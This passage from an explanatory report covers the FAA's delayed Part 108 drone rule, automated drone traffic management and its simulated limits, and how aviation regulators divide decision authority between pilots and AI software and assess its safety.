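This is reassuring about the past, but we cannot infer from it how safe Part 108 would be. The count covers only cases that the NTSB investigated, so it may leave out minor or unreported collisions. It also does not include hours flown, so we cannot calculate a rate from it alone. For most of that period, drones flew mainly within sight of their operators, who could look out for other aircraft.

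Near misses are more common but harder to count. For years, the FAA has received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Some of these may have been birds or balloons, and a drone that was sighted may not have come dangerously close. But the Embry-Riddle study suggests that pilots don't see most small drones, so many close encounters probably go unreported. AOPA says it knows of numerous cases in which a drone came within feet of an aircraft, but gives no total.

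AOPA also pointed to an accident in Arizona in October 2025, when two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane within minutes of each other. The accident raises doubts about the drones' obstacle detection, but it is weak evidence about mid-air collisions because a crane does not broadcast its position or move like an aircraft.

Better data would include every avoidance manoeuvre, how close the aircraft came, and how many hours the drones flew. The FAA has proposed reporting requirements for Part 108 operators, which could supply some of this. But a drone's records would not include a glider it never detected, so regulators would also need independent tracking, in at least a few areas, of aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

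### Where the rule stands

A law passed in May 2024 gave the FAA four months to publish its proposal and 16 months after publication to issue the final rule. The proposal came out nearly 11 months late, on 7 August 2025. An executive order had called for a final rule by 1 February 2026, but the FAA was still gathering opinions then.

It had received about 3,100 comments, more than half of them about right of way. On 28 January 2026 it reopened comments for 14 days on that subject and on electronic conspicuity. The rule would make a pilot's right of way depend on carrying a portable device, and most of its seven questions were about these devices, including whether any suitable ones existed, how soon manufacturers could sell them, and whether they could keep the pilot anonymous.

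The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The agency may have changed the right-of-way provisions, but the text was not public. The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The 16-month deadline passed on 7 December, and the rule's status had not changed by the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until a final rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or exemptions to fly beyond visual line of sight, and small drones still have to give way to all other aircraft.

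## Automated traffic management for drones

Right-of-way rules determine which aircraft gives way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft. Delivery drones from rival companies also have to stay clear of one another, and controllers could not keep them apart by radio. On the busy frequency before the Washington collision, transmissions came at a rate of about 900 an hour. If each drone flight needed three instructions, each with a readback, 150 flights an hour would produce 900 transmissions, enough to keep a frequency continuously busy. Researchers have simulated up to 600 drone flights an hour in one small part of Denver.

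### Competing providers and a shared directory

Drone traffic management is called UTM in the United States and U-space in Europe. According to GAO, in the American version the FAA sets the rules and drone operators coordinate their own flights through service providers. NASA, which developed much of the concept, wanted to avoid burdening air traffic controllers while leaving authority over the airspace with the regulator.

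The providers exchange data under ASTM F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). A shared directory records roughly where each planned flight is and which provider manages it. The providers then send each other the details directly, so no central computer holds every flight plan. Several synchronised copies of the directory run at once, so a provider can switch to another if one fails.

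### One delivery flight, step by step

Under the standard, a delivery goes through these steps:

1. The operator's provider turns the route into a chain of four-dimensional volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start time and an end time. Each block has to be big enough to absorb the drone's navigation and steering errors, and its time window has to allow for wind and a late departure.
2. The provider asks the directory who else has plans nearby. The directory uses a coarse map, so it catches every real overlap but also returns some plans that are merely close.
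3. The provider fetches those plans and compares them with its own. Two plans conflict if a block from each shares at least one point in space and their time windows overlap.
4. If the plans conflict, the flight with lower priority has to replan. Between equals, the flight planned first keeps its place, unless the regulator lets such flights overlap.
5. The provider registers the conflict-free plan, which becomes "accepted". If a nearby plan has changed in the meantime, the provider has to repeat the check.
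6. The operator, or its software, activates the plan and the drone takes off.
7. The provider compares the drone's reported position with its blocks. If the drone strays or stops reporting for too long, the plan becomes "nonconforming". The provider adds blocks showing where the drone might go and alerts the providers of nearby flights, which can ask for its position.
8. A drone that gets back to a conflict-free plan in time becomes active again. Otherwise its plan becomes "contingent" and can only end. The provider deletes the plan when the flight is over.

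An advantage of sharing blocks of airspace rather than routes is that only the drone's own provider needs to know how accurately the drone flies, because the size of the blocks already accounts for its accuracy.

The standard deliberately lets each provider decide how to find a new route in step 4. A provider may delay the flight, send it another way or change its height. Sometimes it will find no solution, and the drone will have to stay on the ground.

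### Two crossing flights and a medical delivery

Suppose drones A and B belong to different companies and their routes cross. A's company files its flight plan first. A will take off at 12:00:00 and fly at 20 metres per second, and the crossing is 2,400 metres away, in the middle of a block of airspace 600 metres long. A will be in that block from 12:01:45 to 12:02:15. Its provider adds ten seconds at each end, so the reservation runs from 12:01:35 to 12:02:25.

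B then files a plan that needs the crossing from 12:01:45 to 12:02:35. The plan has the same priority but was filed later, so B's provider delays take-off by 45 seconds. Before either drone leaves, a hospital files a plan for a priority flight that needs the crossing from 12:02:00 to 12:02:40. This overlaps both reservations, so both drones' providers have to replan, and the result depends on which does so first.

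| Time reserved at the crossing | Drone A | Drone B | Medical drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After B's first delay | 12:01:35–12:02:25 | 12:02:30–12:03:20 | None |
| A's provider replans first | 12:02:45–12:03:35 | 12:03:40–12:04:30 | 12:02:00–12:02:40 |
| B's provider replans first | 12:03:40–12:04:30 | 12:02:45–12:03:35 | 12:02:00–12:02:40 |

The medical flight adds 140 seconds of delay in total, whichever drone's provider is quicker. If A's is quicker, each drone is delayed by 70 seconds. If B's is quicker, A is delayed by 125 seconds and B by 15.

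If A were already in the air, it might slow down, hover or take a detour. If no conflict-free plan existed, the drones would have to rely on avoiding each other in flight, which the standard does not cover.

### Eight thousand deliveries in North Texas

The busiest American test of this system is around Dallas. In 2024 the FAA allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace there. *Commercial drones clear major hurdle in Dallas* (Axios, 2024) called this a first for US aviation. In May 2025, Wing and the food delivery company Flytrex began coordinating their daily flights automatically, according to their announcement on Business Wire.

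*Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a Flytrex press release published by sUAS News, reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in January and February 2026 in Little Elm and Wylie, where their delivery areas overlap. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than ten hours a day. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. Flytrex reports that the system resolved every conflict between flight plans and that there were "zero airspace conflicts".

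This shows that two competitors can run the system every day, but it is weak evidence about collisions. The software accepts only plans that do not conflict, so its design largely guarantees a perfect score. The release does not give better measures, such as how often drones left their blocks, how close they came to each other, or how many flights the system delayed or refused.

Traffic was also lighter than in the simulations. Eight thousand flights over 31 days is about 260 a day, or at most 26 an hour across both areas if they were spread over ten hours or more. But daily flights in February were more than three times the January level. This growth, or flights by other operators, may explain why the release's headline gives nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month.

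### Density, participation and wind

Simulations can test much heavier traffic. In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 to 600 flights an hour in two settings. In the first, drones flew out and back at random over an area of 25 by 25 kilometres. The second simulated parcel deliveries, inspections and other flights over a 5 by 5 kilometre area of Denver. In both, checking flight plans before take-off cut collisions between drones by about 99 percent, however dense the traffic.

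That figure assumes every operator takes part. At 75 percent participation, the benefit fell by 25 percent in the simple set-up and 41 percent in Denver. The check protects a pair of drones only when both take part. If encounters were random, that would be true of 56 percent of pairs (0.75 × 0.75), so the benefit would fall by 44 percent, which is close to the Denver result. With a 41 percent fall, about 42 of every 100 collisions that would happen without the system would remain, compared with one at full participation.

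Results were much the same whether drones stayed inside their planned blocks 95 or 99 percent of the time. But Evans and colleagues, most of whom worked for Airbus's drone traffic business, did not account for weather.

Wind makes all the drones on a route early or late together. A drone flying at 20 metres per second into a headwind of 3 metres per second has a ground speed of 17 metres per second. Over 10 kilometres, it arrives 88 seconds late, long after its reserved time at a crossing.

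Pradeep, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Studies of 4D Volume-based Pre-departure Strategic Deconfliction under Wind Uncertainty*, tested this for NASA with 1,000 simulated deliveries per run around San Francisco. They planned the flights without wind, then simulated winds of up to 3 metres per second with in-flight avoidance switched off. In some runs, they estimated about one collision per 1,000 flights. Longer blocks did not reliably help, and they reduced the number of departures because each flight reserved shared airspace for longer. For example, a single crossing can take 72 flights an hour if each reserves it for 50 seconds, but only 36 if each reserves it for 100.

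Having the drones hold their speed over the ground to within 5 percent did help, and no two drones came within 50 feet of each other in those runs. A drone has to fly faster through the air to do this in a headwind, which probably uses more battery, and a strong enough wind would make it impossible. The collision rate is a pessimistic estimate, since a real operator would plan with a forecast and most drones would have some way to avoid collisions. Still, the two studies together suggest that keeping to the plan matters more than Evans and colleagues found, at least when wind delays many drones at once.

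### When everyone replans at once

In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) simulated a sudden airspace closure, such as one for a VIP visit. Forty planned flights, split between two providers, needed new plans. Meanwhile, a drone already in the air had drifted from its plan. If it didn't get a new one within 60 seconds, it would have to declare a contingency and perhaps end its flight early.

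When all 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest conflict checks took nearly 30 seconds. That is about half the time available to the airborne drone, and the rest must cover calculating a route, approving it and sending it to the drone.

The delay comes from step 5. A provider that has nearly finished its check must start again if another provider registers a nearby plan first. If new plans arrive at random, the chance of finishing without an interruption is

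chance = e^(−new plans per second × seconds per check)

When a check takes one second, 82 percent of checks succeed the first time if a new plan arrives every five seconds, but only 37 percent do if one arrives every second. Repeating the failed checks adds to the load. Jessen ran one scenario on one computer, so a real network might reach its limit at a different point. But the design itself causes the repeated checks, and Jessen proposes letting urgent requests from drones in flight go first.

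The same race affects fairness. One flight in the simulation always lost its place to a flight from the other provider. When Jessen slowed that provider's connection to the directory, the losing flight began to get through. A company could therefore gain priority over its rivals by moving its computers closer to the directory, much as drone B in the example gained 110 seconds over A by replanning first.

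ASTM's 2021 standard does not set a fairness requirement, but providers must keep records that could inform one. A planned update, *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management*, is intended to cover priority, negotiation and fairness. A simple improvement would be to let flights displaced by an emergency replan in their original order, regardless of connection speed.

### What the network cannot see

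A crewed flight, such as a glider or helicopter, appears in the network only if an authorised body marks its airspace as restricted. Even then, the provider only passes on the information, and the drone's operator has to act on it. Drones whose operators do not take part do not appear either.

The provider can tell that a drone has failed when its reports stop or show it outside its blocks, but may not know where the drone is after that. If the operator has lost all control, the standard's fallback is to mark everywhere the drone could still reach. A drone with ten minutes of battery left at 20 metres per second could be anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. Warning every flight in that area would be safe but would stop deliveries across much of a city.

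Wrong positions are harder to catch because the provider normally relies on the position the drone itself reports. If faulty satellite navigation puts that position 200 metres off, the autopilot steers by the wrong position and the provider compares the same wrong position with the plan. The drone then appears to be following its plan while it flies through someone else's block of airspace. Catching this error takes an independent measurement, such as one from ground radar.

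Drones need a way to avoid each other and other aircraft in flight. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) argues that designers of UTM have recognised this need but have not settled which radio channel drones would use to communicate with each other, what the messages would contain, how recent the data must be, or how a drone would verify the sender.

### Who watches, and what they can override

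Each operator's own staff monitor its drones, with as much automation as the company chooses. No air traffic controller approves the plans or watches the drones. The staff can cancel a flight or declare a contingency at almost any stage. They cannot activate a plan that has a forbidden conflict, and they cannot order another company's drone to move. If a stray drone enters their drone's airspace, they or their software must decide how to respond.

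The standard does not specify how a warning must reach them, so a text message or an email would comply. That seems too lax, because several of Wing's pilots missed a weather update that came with no alarm.

There is little evidence on how well people supervise a network like this. The closest evidence comes from air traffic control, where seeing what a program was reacting to helped controllers judge its advice. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing a path-planning program's reasoning improved people's understanding. They caution that people who can inspect a program's steps may not understand them, and that only tests with users can show whether they do.

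A drone supervisor may need explanations even more than a controller does, because another company's plan often causes the delay. If the message is only "Plan rejected", the supervisor has to guess the cause and length of the delay. "Medical flight at the crossing until 12:02:40, next free time 12:02:45" would show that a short wait is enough. Providers already exchange the times needed for such a message.

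### The United States and Europe

The American system grew out of an industry effort, and the European one began with a law.

| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis | Companies join an FAA evaluation | Regulations that have applied since January 2023 |
| Where it operates | Where participating companies' flights overlap | Zones that each country chooses to designate |
| Check before flight | Providers compare plans with one another | A provider must authorise the flight and resolves conflicts when it does so |
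| Crewed aircraft | No duty to inform the drone network | Must make their position available in a zone if they are not under air traffic control |

In the United States, 17 providers and operators had joined the evaluation by January 2026. They sign an agreement on governance and data sharing, and the FAA approves their services individually, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The proposed Part 108 rule would replace this with a formal system. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that providers would need an FAA certificate under a new Part 146. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* notes that a drone company could still act as its own provider.

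In U-space, the provider's job continues after take-off. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes alerts to pilots and providers when drones' current movements suggest a conflict. The American and European systems may still use much of the same software, since European guidance names the F3548 standard as a possible way to comply.

Europe has more complete rules than the United States, which has a clearer record of daily commercial use. How much traffic U-space handles in 2026 is hard to judge, because a regulation can be in force even if a country has not designated a zone or no company flies in it. Britain, outside the EU, is further behind. sUAS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management Certification Consultation* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the British regulator was still asking for comments on its "initial thoughts" about the system's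 design.

### Near airports

A drone needs permission to enter controlled airspace even if its flight plan is conflict-free. In the United States, an operator can get that permission for low flights through LAANC, a separate automated service. In Europe, controllers can temporarily shrink a U-space zone to make room for crewed traffic.

Controllers also need to know when a drone goes astray. The FAA's list of possible UTM services includes a "risk message", which a provider would send to warn air traffic controllers that a drone may interfere with an aircraft they are controlling. The controller would have no radio contact with the drone and could only move the other aircraft, so the message would have to include where the drone might go and for how long. These messages would also have to be rare, or busy controllers would ignore them as they do some other alarms.

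The FAA is still working out how to handle drones close to airports. A programme it began in 2026 will study drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

### Extending the idea to larger aircraft

AirPro News' *NASA UTM Architecture Targets Drones and Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that NASA is adapting UTM for air taxis and emergency response. The FAA has outlined a similar network of providers for aircraft carrying passengers over cities.

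NASA researchers have proposed digital flight rules as a third option alongside visual and instrument rules. An aircraft would share its planned path and use data and software, rather than a pilot's eyes or a controller's instructions, to stay clear of other aircraft. It could fly in cloud, as under instrument rules, but choose its own route, much as a pilot does under visual rules.

Flytrex calls its Texas operation a proof of concept for autonomous air traffic control, but managing airliners would be a big step from coordinating food deliveries by drone. Holding a drone on the ground for a minute does little harm, but an airliner already in flight cannot stop and wait. Faster aircraft also need more reserved space. A block that takes 30 seconds to cross is 600 metres long for a drone flying at 20 metres per second and 7.5 kilometres long for an airliner flying at 250 metres per second.

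Getting aircraft to participate is probably the biggest obstacle. The simulated benefit fell sharply when a quarter of drones did not take part, and many aircraft at low altitude do not share their plans. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about whether to resolve conflicts in advance or during flight. Digital separation for larger aircraft would be easiest to introduce where every aircraft has to take part, such as on dedicated air taxi routes or at the high altitudes where all flights already file plans.

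## Dividing authority between people and machines, and showing that it is safe

With digital separation for larger aircraft, software would make decisions that pilots and controllers make today. Before that can happen, designers have to assign each decision to a person or to software, and then convince a regulator that the arrangement is safe.

### Allocating a function step by step

Engineers call the division of authority between people and machines function allocation. They list the functions a flight requires, such as staying clear of traffic or choosing where to land, and break each into steps. Sakakeeny and colleagues use four steps: acquire information, assess it, plan a solution and carry it out. For each step, they decide which person or system has the authority to act and which only assist. The candidates are the controller, the remote pilot, the software that supports each of them,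 and the aircraft's own software.

Who should have authority can change within a minute. In one example, two uncrewed aircraft are on converging paths. The air traffic controller has the main role while the conflict is distant, the remote pilot takes over when there is no time left to relay an instruction, and the aircraft takes over when the pilot could not react in time. Authority has to pass to the software sooner if the pilot is looking after several aircraft. If the control link fails, the aircraft needs full authority from the start.

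An older method gives each task to the human or the machine, whichever is better at it. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues object in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that this treats tasks as independent. A computer is better at collecting weather and fuel data, for example, but a pilot who no longer collects them may not know enough to judge the computer's plan.

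### Three ways to divert a flight

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a prototype that helps a crew choose another airport when bad weather or a closure rules out their destination. The prototype weighs factors such as runway length, fuel and passengers' connections. The crew discuss the options with it and stay in charge, but designers could give the same software more authority.

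| Step | Software advises | Software acts unless vetoed | Software decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect weather, fuel and runway data | Software | Software | Software |
| Compare airports | Software and pilot | Software | Software |
| Choose one | Pilot | Software, but the pilot has 60 seconds to object | Software |
| Change the route | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Failure it invites | Pilot accepts bad advice | Pilot's silence counts as consent | Nobody questions bad data |

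Suppose Lisbon, the nearest suitable airport, has just closed, but the software's data do not yet show this. When used to advise the pilot, the software lists Lisbon first. A busy pilot may accept Lisbon because the list looks complete. One pilot in the Munich experiment overlooked the same closure without any software, so the pilot is a useful check only with a separate source of information and time to read it.

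With a veto, the 60 seconds may run out while the pilot is talking to the cabin crew. The danger is that the pilot does not realise the aircraft has a new destination. The wrong turn itself does little harm, because at 480 knots the aircraft covers only eight nautical miles in 60 seconds.

If the software decides alone, a supervisor on the ground might still be able to overrule it after an alert, but its data show Lisbon as open and so would not trigger one.

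### EASA's levels of AI

In a concept paper from March 2024, EASA classified AI systems by how much authority they leave to the person using them.

| Level | What the software does | Person's authority | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Collects or analyses information | Full | Predicting a flight path |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts, but the person can check and override everything | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
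| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks flexibly | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Runs the operation, with a person who can override it for safety after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |
| 3B | Runs the operation with nobody involved | None | A flight without a supervisor |

The three versions of the diversion software would be classified as Levels 1B, 2A and 3, though the second qualifies as 2A only if the pilot can follow and override its actions in practice. A system keeps the same level throughout a flight, based on its most autonomous function. Software that only gives advice in cruise but can land the aircraft without oversight would therefore count as advanced automation. The 2024 scheme covers only systems that use machine learning, so MCAS, the conventional software on the 737 MAX, would not have been given a level.

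Each level needs a different interface:

- At Level 1, the display has to explain the advice well enough, and early enough, for the person to judge it.
- At Level 2A, the split of tasks is fixed in advance, and the system has to report what it has decided and done.
- At Level 2B, the split can change during the flight, so the person and the software must be able to communicate in both directions. EASA gives the example of software that manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude. Either can take over a task, but both must never have the same one at once.
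- At Level 3A, the person depends on alerts, which have to arrive in time and carry enough information for a decision.
- At Level 3B, nobody needs a display in flight, but investigators still need records that explain what the software did.

The EUROCONTROL work turned needs like these into 165 detailed requirements and tried them on three prototypes. One was an assistant for airport tower controllers that carries out routine tasks unless the controller vetoes them. The trials suggest that design teams can use such a list but don't show that the resulting systems are safer.

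### Where the rules stand

EASA's levels are guidance, not law. However, the agency has already applied its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the ordinary rules do not cover.

Formal rules are still at the stage of a first proposal, which EASA (2026) dates to 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, for separate areas of aviation.

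Level 3 is further behind. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that covers it for the first time, including operations with or without a remote supervisor, and took comments until 12 August.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and does not create new requirements. The agency intends to fit AI into the existing approval system as far as possible, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only systems whose models are fixed at approval. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". This difference is partly one of vocabulary, since EASA also notes that software has no situation awareness, only a representation of the situation.

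US rules already limit how much authority a designer can give to software. For airliners, Section 25.1302 requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene. Neogi and colleagues point out that such rules assume the aircraft is a tool and that a pilot is responsible for its safe operation.

ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft, which were due to apply from 26 November 2026, still assume that a pilot is in command but move that pilot to the ground. Part IV of Annex 6, which covers international operations, requires the operator to put a remote pilot in command of each flight. The aircraft may fly itself if the link is lost, but it follows a plan that people chose beforehand. The standards therefore offer no route to approval for an aircraft at Level 3B.

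### How many trials a modest claim needs

Regulators express safety targets as rates. On a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate these rates for hardware. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

This does not work for software, which has no random failures of that kind. Developers of conventional software instead follow strict procedures meant to find and remove errors. With machine learning, errors can also come from the training data, so EASA also wants evidence about the data and the training process, an approach it calls learning assurance.

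A pilot's response is even harder to quantify. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilot responds correctly. If pilots fail to do so one time in 100, the fault will cause one loss per 10 million flight hours, which is still 100 times the target rate.

Even that modest claim about pilots takes a lot of evidence. If they really failed once in 100 times, the chance of seeing *n* trials in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that they do better, testers need enough successes to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

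n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a single failure. If one pilot fails, the total rises to 473.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| Pilots fail less than once in 10 times | 29 |
| Less than once in 100 | 299 |
| Less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Less than once in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Only the last row would meet the airliner target in this example. All nine Munich crews completed their checklists correctly, but by the same arithmetic, that result rules out only a failure rate above 28 percent.

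Each trial also needs a new crew, because a pilot who has experienced the surprise once will expect it next time. EASA's researchers took ten months to recruit five crews for their sleep experiment, and at that pace 299 crews would take about 50 years. Paying the pilots would speed up recruitment, but even a large experiment would cover only one fault in one cockpit, with pilots who knew they were in a simulator.

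Analysts therefore rely heavily on judgement. The standard method for assessing an aircraft's failures requires them to describe how the crew will respond to each one. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to improve how designers do this, but the resulting guidance was still a draft in 2025. Neogi and colleagues argue that a pilot may not be a valid safeguard against a failure if there is too little time to respond, if the pilot cannot keep track of the situation, or if the necessary skill has faded. Some air taxis may have failures that no pilot could fix, such as a fault in the software that balances eight rotors.

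### Searching for dangerous combinations

In hazard analysis, analysts look for ways an accident could happen without calculating how often it would. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT developed one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw the people and machines as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then ask when each command could create danger, for example by coming too late or not at all.

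Dangerous situations can also arise from two commands that are each reasonable. An extension of the method therefore looks at combinations of commands from several controllers. For the diversion software, it might turn up these:

- The pilot and the software each leave it to the other to tell air traffic control.
- Both change the route, but to different airports.
- The software hands control back during the approach, before the pilot knows how little fuel is left.
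- The pilot is responsible for the choice of airport but cannot see the fuel calculation behind it.

Each of these can happen without any component breaking, so an analysis of equipment failures could miss them all. They are hard to find because there are so many combinations to check. Ten commands that a controller can either give or withhold produce 1,024 combinations, before the analyst considers timing. The MIT researchers group similar cases and concentrate on the most important.

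They also examined 101 interactions between controllers in existing and planned aerospace systems. The planned systems tended to have more complex cooperation, such as authority that moves back and forth. Most of the examples came from research papers on teaming, so they may not represent the industry, but they suggest that this kind of analysis will become more necessary.

Hazard analysis can find only hazards that the analysts' model allows for. Researchers at Iowa State University pointed out that automated checks of a design have the same limit, because a clean result does not show that the design is safe if the model omits a dangerous scenario.

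Mathematical proof has a similar limit when it covers the software but assumes how the pilot will react to its warnings. A team led by Collins Aerospace built an automated co-pilot that learned how large a sensor error had to be before a pilot wanted a warning, and proved that the system met its stated requirements. However, the training runs used a script in place of a pilot. The learned settings stabilised after about 35 runs and were sensitive to their starting values.

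### Staged approval and monitoring in service

No analysis can reveal every risk, so regulators can begin with operations in which a mistake would do less harm. Neogi and colleagues suggest using new kinds of crewless or lightly crewed aircraft for jobs such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk could also benefit greatly. Regulators have taken a similar approach to small drones, granting waivers for one operation at a time.

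Early stages produce little evidence about rare accidents. Flying 10,000 hours without an accident shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that a fleet's accident rate is below about one per 3,300 hours. Experience from one use may also not apply to another. A firefighting crew works with specialists in airspace closed to most other traffic, whereas an air taxi carries passengers over a city, among buildings and helicopters.

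Monitoring can continue after full approval to collect more data. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, misuse, cyber threats, and "data drift", which occurs when conditions in service no longer match the training data. Operators can also record how often people override the software and whether each override was justified.

Accident-free hours are weaker evidence of safety after a major software update, because some of those hours were flown with the old software. Operators also have to decide what to record before they know what will go wrong. Ordinary reports are especially likely to miss the times when a person quietly prevents a problem, so an airline could remove a human task without knowing that it had been useful.

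### Whether a nominal supervisor is a safeguard

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can provide this oversight only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates only an illusion of control.

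In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems look safe without explaining what the human does. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the person.

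This supports removing a human check that makes decisions worse, but the evidence is indirect for aviation because the review covered decision systems in general, not pilots dealing with emergencies. A person and a machine working together can also do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than the person alone. An average over ordinary decisions gives little weight to the rare case in which the software fails completely, which is the main reason for keeping a pilot.

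In a simulation closer to aviation, researchers at Pennsylvania State University modelled a day of 60 delivery flights by five electric vehicles, one of which had a failing battery. Every monitoring arrangement they tested made errors in detecting the failure. Accuracy depended on which agents had which information and when they checked, and busy agents checked too late or not at all. The agents were computer models, so the errors came from how the work was organised, without any human boredom or fatigue.

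The argument for keeping people is that they can handle problems the designers overlooked. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent of them, and in more than 45 percent of those cases the crew had no checklist for the problem. Software that could only follow published procedures would have had none to use in those cases. However, the review selected incidents that pilots had handled successfully, so its figures don't show how often pilots fail or cause the problem themselves. The pilots were also on board, with far more information and control than a supervisor watching ten aircraft would have.

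Both sides have good evidence, but it comes from different situations. A person should count as a safeguard against a particular failure only if they have time to notice it, understand it and act. Someone supervising a diversion may have half an hour to discover that Lisbon airport is closed. The same person may have only seconds to correct a wrong avoidance manoeuvre, and studies of remote pilots' response times suggest that some would be too late. The safety case could reasonably include that person as a safeguard for the diversion but not for the manoeuvre.

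An aircraft can still carry a pilot even if its safety calculation does not rely on one. A pilot who cannot stop a sudden failure may still land the aircraft afterwards. But if a required human approval only adds delay, or a human veto is more often wrong than right, removing it makes the flight safer. Simulations can test this by running the same encounters with and without the human step.

Sakakeeny and colleagues leave open whether the remote pilot should remain responsible for what the aircraft does when the aircraft has the authority to manoeuvre. Holding the pilot responsible obliges the pilot to monitor the aircraft, which is useful if the pilot can intervene, but otherwise a distraction.

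It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could actually control. A supervisor who ignores a clear alert with a minute left to act should answer for it. If the alert never sounded, the questions should go to the manufacturer that designed it, the company that decided how many aircraft one person would watch, and the regulator that accepted both decisions.

The public may want operators to be able to intervene at any moment. In July 2026, money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reported that EASA was preparing a survey on this question and on whether people would accept AI that makes decisions. If most people want operators to have this ability, regulators could require an override button for every function, but nobody would be able to press it in time during the fastest failures.
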